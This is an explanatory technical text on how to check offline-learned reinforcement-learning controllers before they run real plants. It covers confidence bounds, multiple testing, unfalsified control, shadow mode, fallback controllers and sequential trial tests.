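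Thomas and colleagues also tested less strict bounds. One of these, the bootstrap, resamples the recorded episodes (2,000 times in their tests) and computes a bound from the spread of the resulting averages. It assumes that the recorded episodes represent the full range of possible ones, so its error rate is only approximately δ. On mountain car, the strict bound could approve a better policy after 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate, while the bootstrap could do so after as few as 50. The gate wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of the mountain car tests, although the setting allowed 5%.

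*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extends the idea from the return to any harm that a user can measure. It calls the result a Seldonian problem, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, and Thomas and co-authors presented the approach to a wider audience in *Science* in 2019. The designer of a learning algorithm must ensure that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is positive if that policy behaves unacceptably. The user chooses g and δ, and can set several such conditions.

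For a chiller plant, one g could be the old rules' return minus the candidate's, and another could be the share of hours above a temperature limit minus 1%. Separate conditions are useful because a bound on the return covers only the average. A policy that scores 0.9 on 98 days and 0 on the two days when it shuts down the plant still averages 0.88. More conditions require more data, but the increase is moderate. If a team splits a 5% error probability evenly across 24 sensor limits, Hoeffding's margin for 100 episodes rises from 0.12 for a single limit to 0.18 for each of the 24.

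### Testing many candidates and keeping the best

A 95% bound is valid for one candidate chosen without looking at the test data. If a team tests 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the old controller, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. (This assumes independent errors. Candidates tested on the same log share some of their errors, which lowers the figure.)

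The highest score among several candidate policies is too high on average. If 20 policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.09 above the true value.

The split in the safety test avoids both problems because the team evaluates only one candidate on the test set. A team that wants to test all 20 candidates can instead give each an error probability of 0.05/20. Hoeffding's bound then requires exactly twice as many episodes for the same margin.

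A team whose candidate fails will probably change something and try again. If the team reuses the test set, the earlier result has already influenced the new candidate. Thomas and colleagues describe an algorithm that discards its test data whenever it accepts a new policy. They prefer a version that keeps the data because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of the extra data to outweigh it.

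Using fresh data for every test keeps each test valid, but the risk of accepting a bad policy still adds up over a project. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) put the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds, each with an error rate of at most δ, at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. Ten rounds at 5% can therefore carry a total risk of up to 50%, and a team that expects ten rounds can keep the total to 5% by using 0.5% for each.

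### What a confidence interval leaves out

These intervals cover chance variation from the limited number of episodes, but not bias from wrong action probabilities or unrecorded causes. They also don't cover changes in the plant after the log ends. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the plant changes in this way.

Actions missing from the log affect each method differently. With importance sampling and returns that are never negative, they can only make the estimate too low, so the lower bound remains valid. With fitted Q evaluation and learned models, they can make the estimate too high or too low. In the earlier example of regression on the one-line log, the model predicted a factor of 0.80 for candidate B instead of the correct 1.05. With 10,000 logged steps, a bootstrap interval around that prediction would run from about 0.79 to 0.81.

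In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) tested a gate for approving learned policies on the mountain car task. In each round, they collected 300 new episodes, trained on 20 and used the other 280 to compute a bootstrap lower bound on the learned policy's performance. With weighted importance sampling, the gate never detected that the learned policy had become better than the old one. With a learned model or a doubly robust estimate, it detected the improvement, in one case by the fourth round. This result is harder to interpret because the old policy took a random action 30% of the time, which gave the model varied data to learn from. On a plant controlled by fixed rules, the same gate could approve a bad policy with high confidence. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) applied this kind of gate to more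 tasks and to medical data.

### Why a correlated score can be a weak gate

Many offline scores come with no bound, and teams use them because they correlate with real results. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 20 of them good, if the gate passed 30% of the bad ones instead of 10%, it would let through 18 good policies and 24 bad ones, so only 43% of those that passed would be good.

If the scores of good and bad policies are each normally distributed with the same spread, this gate's pass rates imply a correlation of about 0.59 between a policy's score and whether it is good. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold on that score.

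| Good policies that pass | Bad policies that pass | Share of passing policies that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 70% | 10% | 64% |
| 56% | 5% | 74% |
| 30% | 1% | 88% |

To be almost 90% sure that a policy that passes is good, the team has to reject 70% of its good policies. If only 5 of the 100 candidates are good, only 14% of the policies that pass the first threshold are good, instead of 43%.

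A second check with the same pass rates would raise the share of good policies among those that pass from 43% to 69%, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two checks based on the same log often misjudge the same policies. If every bad policy that passes the first check also passes the second, the second check doesn't raise the share.

A 43% chance may be enough for a supervised trial that an operator can stop within seconds, but relying on it for unsupervised control of a furnace would be reckless.

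### Unfalsified control

Control engineers have a gate that needs neither action probabilities nor a model of the plant. Safonov and Tsao proposed it in 1997 under the name *unfalsified control*. It rejects the candidates that the recorded data already contradict. For each candidate, an engineer:

1. works out which target would have made the candidate produce exactly the recorded actions from the recorded measurements;
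2. compares the measurements with that target;
3. rejects the candidate if the difference breaks the specification.

With that target, the candidate would have acted just as the old controller did, and the plant would have responded the same way, so the old data are a real test of the candidate.

Suppose a log shows that a heating power of 2 units holds a room 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. Each candidate controller sets the power to u = k (r − x), where x is the room's temperature and r is the target, both measured relative to outdoors, so r = x + u/k. For a candidate with k = 0.1, the target is 10 + 2/0.1 = 30, so this controller would leave the room 20 degrees short. For k = 4, the target is 10.5 and the room would be half a degree short. A specification that allows an error of 1 degree rejects the first candidate and keeps the second.

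A candidate we keep may still not work. With k = 4, the temperature might swing up and down after every disturbance, which a steady log can't show. On the one-line log, the target is 0.36 x for candidate A and −1.33 x for B. The tracking error is 1.75 times the size of the target in both cases, so a limit on that ratio would reject both candidates or neither.

The method can also run during operation and replace a controller once new data contradict it, but by then a bad controller has already acted on the plant. The method needs a candidate whose target an engineer can solve for, and many neural network policies have no such target.

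### Shadow running and advice to operators

A candidate that passes usually runs in shadow mode, then moves to a stage in which people decide whether to follow its recommendations. Few published projects describe these steps in detail, and the table compares two that do.

| Stage | DeepThermal (coal power plants) | LC-Opt (data-center cooling) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests in a simulator | carried out | carried out |
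| Tests on a small physical system | none reported | proposed |
| Shadow mode | none reported | proposed |
| Advice to operators | carried out at four plants | not in the plan |
| Limited automatic control | none reported | proposed |
| Wider automatic control | none reported | proposed |

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) learned a simulator of the combustion process from each plant's records, then trained a policy on both real and simulated data. They limited the simulator's influence in two ways. They dropped simulated steps where small changes to the input greatly changed the prediction, and they reduced the reward for state-action pairs that were rare in the records.

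In the control room, a screen shows the current value of each setting above the value the policy recommends, with large differences marked in red and medium ones in yellow. The operator decides what to change. The trial is partly closed-loop because the policy's recommendations can affect its later inputs, but only if the operator acts on them.

Most of the published tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. Across six load levels at two plants, the largest rises in combustion efficiency from its starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half-point gain saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

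These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the policy. Each test compares efficiency with its value at the start, and no other unit ran under the usual practice for comparison. The figures are also the highest gains during each test, so fluctuations in the measurement can inflate them. The operators may have paid more attention than usual and ignored bad recommendations. If so, the tests measured the combined performance of the operator and the policy, and automatic control could perform worse.

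In the first phase of the plan in *LC-Opt*, engineers train policies in a simulator of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system and develop safety rules that block dangerous commands. In the second, they would test the simulator and the policies on a small physical cooling system. Shadow mode and limited, supervised control would follow.

All results so far come from simulation. The best policy kept server temperatures in the desired range 96% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard rule-based controller, and the cooling towers used 13% less power. But the results depended heavily on the training method. When a policy controlled only the cooling towers, temperatures stayed in range 79% of the time with one learning algorithm and 45% with another. The plan sets no score or duration for moving from one phase to the next.

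### Limited authority with a fallback

When a policy first acts on its own, engineers can let it move a setting only slightly away from the old controller's choice. They can also return control to the old controller whenever the plant leaves a safe range.

On the one-line plant, a fallback can switch control from candidate B to the old controller when the deviation exceeds 5, and back to B when it falls below 2. B's deviations reached a standard deviation of 42 after 50 steps without this fallback. With it, they rarely go far beyond 5, because the old controller shrinks them by 15% per step.

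The number of takeovers is also informative. B would trigger one after about 15 to 20 steps on average, whereas the deviation exceeds 5 in less than 1% of steps under the old controller and almost never under candidate A. A few hours of limited control would therefore expose a fault in B that a year of shadow mode could not.

The fallback works only if it can still recover the plant when it takes over. With the actuator limit of 3 units from the earlier example, the handover has to happen well before the deviation reaches 15. The handover also must not depend on the sensor that gave the candidate bad readings. Frequent switching can cause problems too on equipment such as chillers, which shouldn't start and stop every few minutes.

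### Spending a small budget of trials

Once a team can run some real trials, it can use them to choose among candidate policies. Konyushova and colleagues (2021) called this active offline policy selection. Their method starts from offline estimates and assumes that policies which choose similar actions earn similar returns, so a trial of one policy also gives information about others.

*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines choosing a policy with training it further. The method uses the offline estimates only to decide which policy to try first. It then trains that policy briefly on the robot, measures its return and forecasts how much it could improve. If the upper end of the forecast falls below another candidate's, the method switches to that candidate.

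The test used four simulated walking robots, with 16 candidates and a budget of 160,000 steps, or 160 full-length episodes. A score of 100 is the best performance any candidate could have reached with further training, and 0 is a random policy's performance.

| How the team uses the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Run the policy with the best offline estimate, no trials | 31.0 |
| Train that policy further with the whole budget | 36.7 |
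| Test all 16 equally and keep the best | 78.5 |
| Choose and train adaptively | 85.0 |

Testing the candidates at all brings the largest gain. The best of the 16 would have scored 79.0 without further training, so equal testing found it nearly every time. Most of the adaptive method's extra gain came from one of the four robots, for which some datasets produced no good candidate. Further training can also make a policy worse. On one walking task, it lowered the average score of the policies with the best offline estimates from 22.7 to 6.1. A team that retrains a policy after it passes a gate should therefore put it through the gate again.

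Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, report consistent gains on a wider set of simulated tasks. In their example of how the method handles risk, a team has three attempts and keeps the best result. A safe option gives 1 point with probability 0.9. A risky option gives 3 points or 2 points with probability 0.1 each, and otherwise nothing. The best plan is to try the risky option first, because the team still has two attempts at the safe one if it fails.

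That reasoning holds only if a failed attempt does no harm beyond using up the attempt. A confidence-bound gate allows a policy to run if its pessimistic estimate is good enough, while these methods run the policy with the best optimistic estimate, which may be one that nobody knows much about. On a real machine, they should choose only among policies that have already passed a safety gate and run with a fallback. The budget would also be large for a slow plant, since 160,000 five-minute steps take about a year and a half.

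Simulated runs can make a small number of real ones more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the same scenarios in both and correct the real average for luck in the choice of scenarios:

corrected average = real average − β × (simulated average on the same scenarios − simulated average on many scenarios)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 20 real trials. In simulation, it succeeds in 60% of the same 20 scenarios but only 50% of 10,000 others, so the 20 were probably easier than usual. Subtracting the 10-point gap multiplied by β = 0.8 gives a corrected success rate of 62%. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9 across scenarios, the best β reduces the variance of the estimate by 81%, making 19 real trials about as informative as 100. A constant bias in the simulator doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels in the difference between the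 two simulated rates.

### Ending a trial early

An engineer who checks a conventional 5% test after every few trials, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference between two equal policies more than 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance is about 19%. *Sequential tests* allow constant checking without raising the error rate above 5%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE for comparing two robot policies. After each pair of trials, it updates a running total X, which starts at 1:

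new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

Scores and ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets ξ from earlier trials. The new policy counts as better once X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If ξ stays at 0.5, each clear win multiplies X by 1.5 and each clear loss halves it, so eight clear wins in a row are enough.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the new policy is no better, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often the engineer checks X.

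Snyder and colleagues applied the N-SCORE test to other teams' existing results. For five tasks on real robots, it needed 286 attempts instead of the original study's 500, although one task remained undecided. An older sequential method needed 260. For five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 attempts instead of 2,000. Much of the saving came from giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. With only success or failure recorded, the best method needed 376 real attempts and 1,280 simulated ones. In a ranking of four policies, the worst could be dropped after 18 attempts, while the others needed about 400 to 500 each.

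An engineer can keep a second running total with the two scores swapped. This total will grow if the new policy is worse, so the engineer can use it to end a bad trial early. Guarding against serious harm requires a fixed limit instead, such as ending the trial the first time the plant reaches a set temperature.

The test assumes that every trial comes from the same set of conditions. In a plant, the weather and the equipment change, so the two controllers should alternate, as they did in the chiller study. If each controller runs for a day at a time, eight straight wins take 16 days. If the team then gives the policy a wider range of settings, it can reach states it couldn't reach before, so X must restart at 1.
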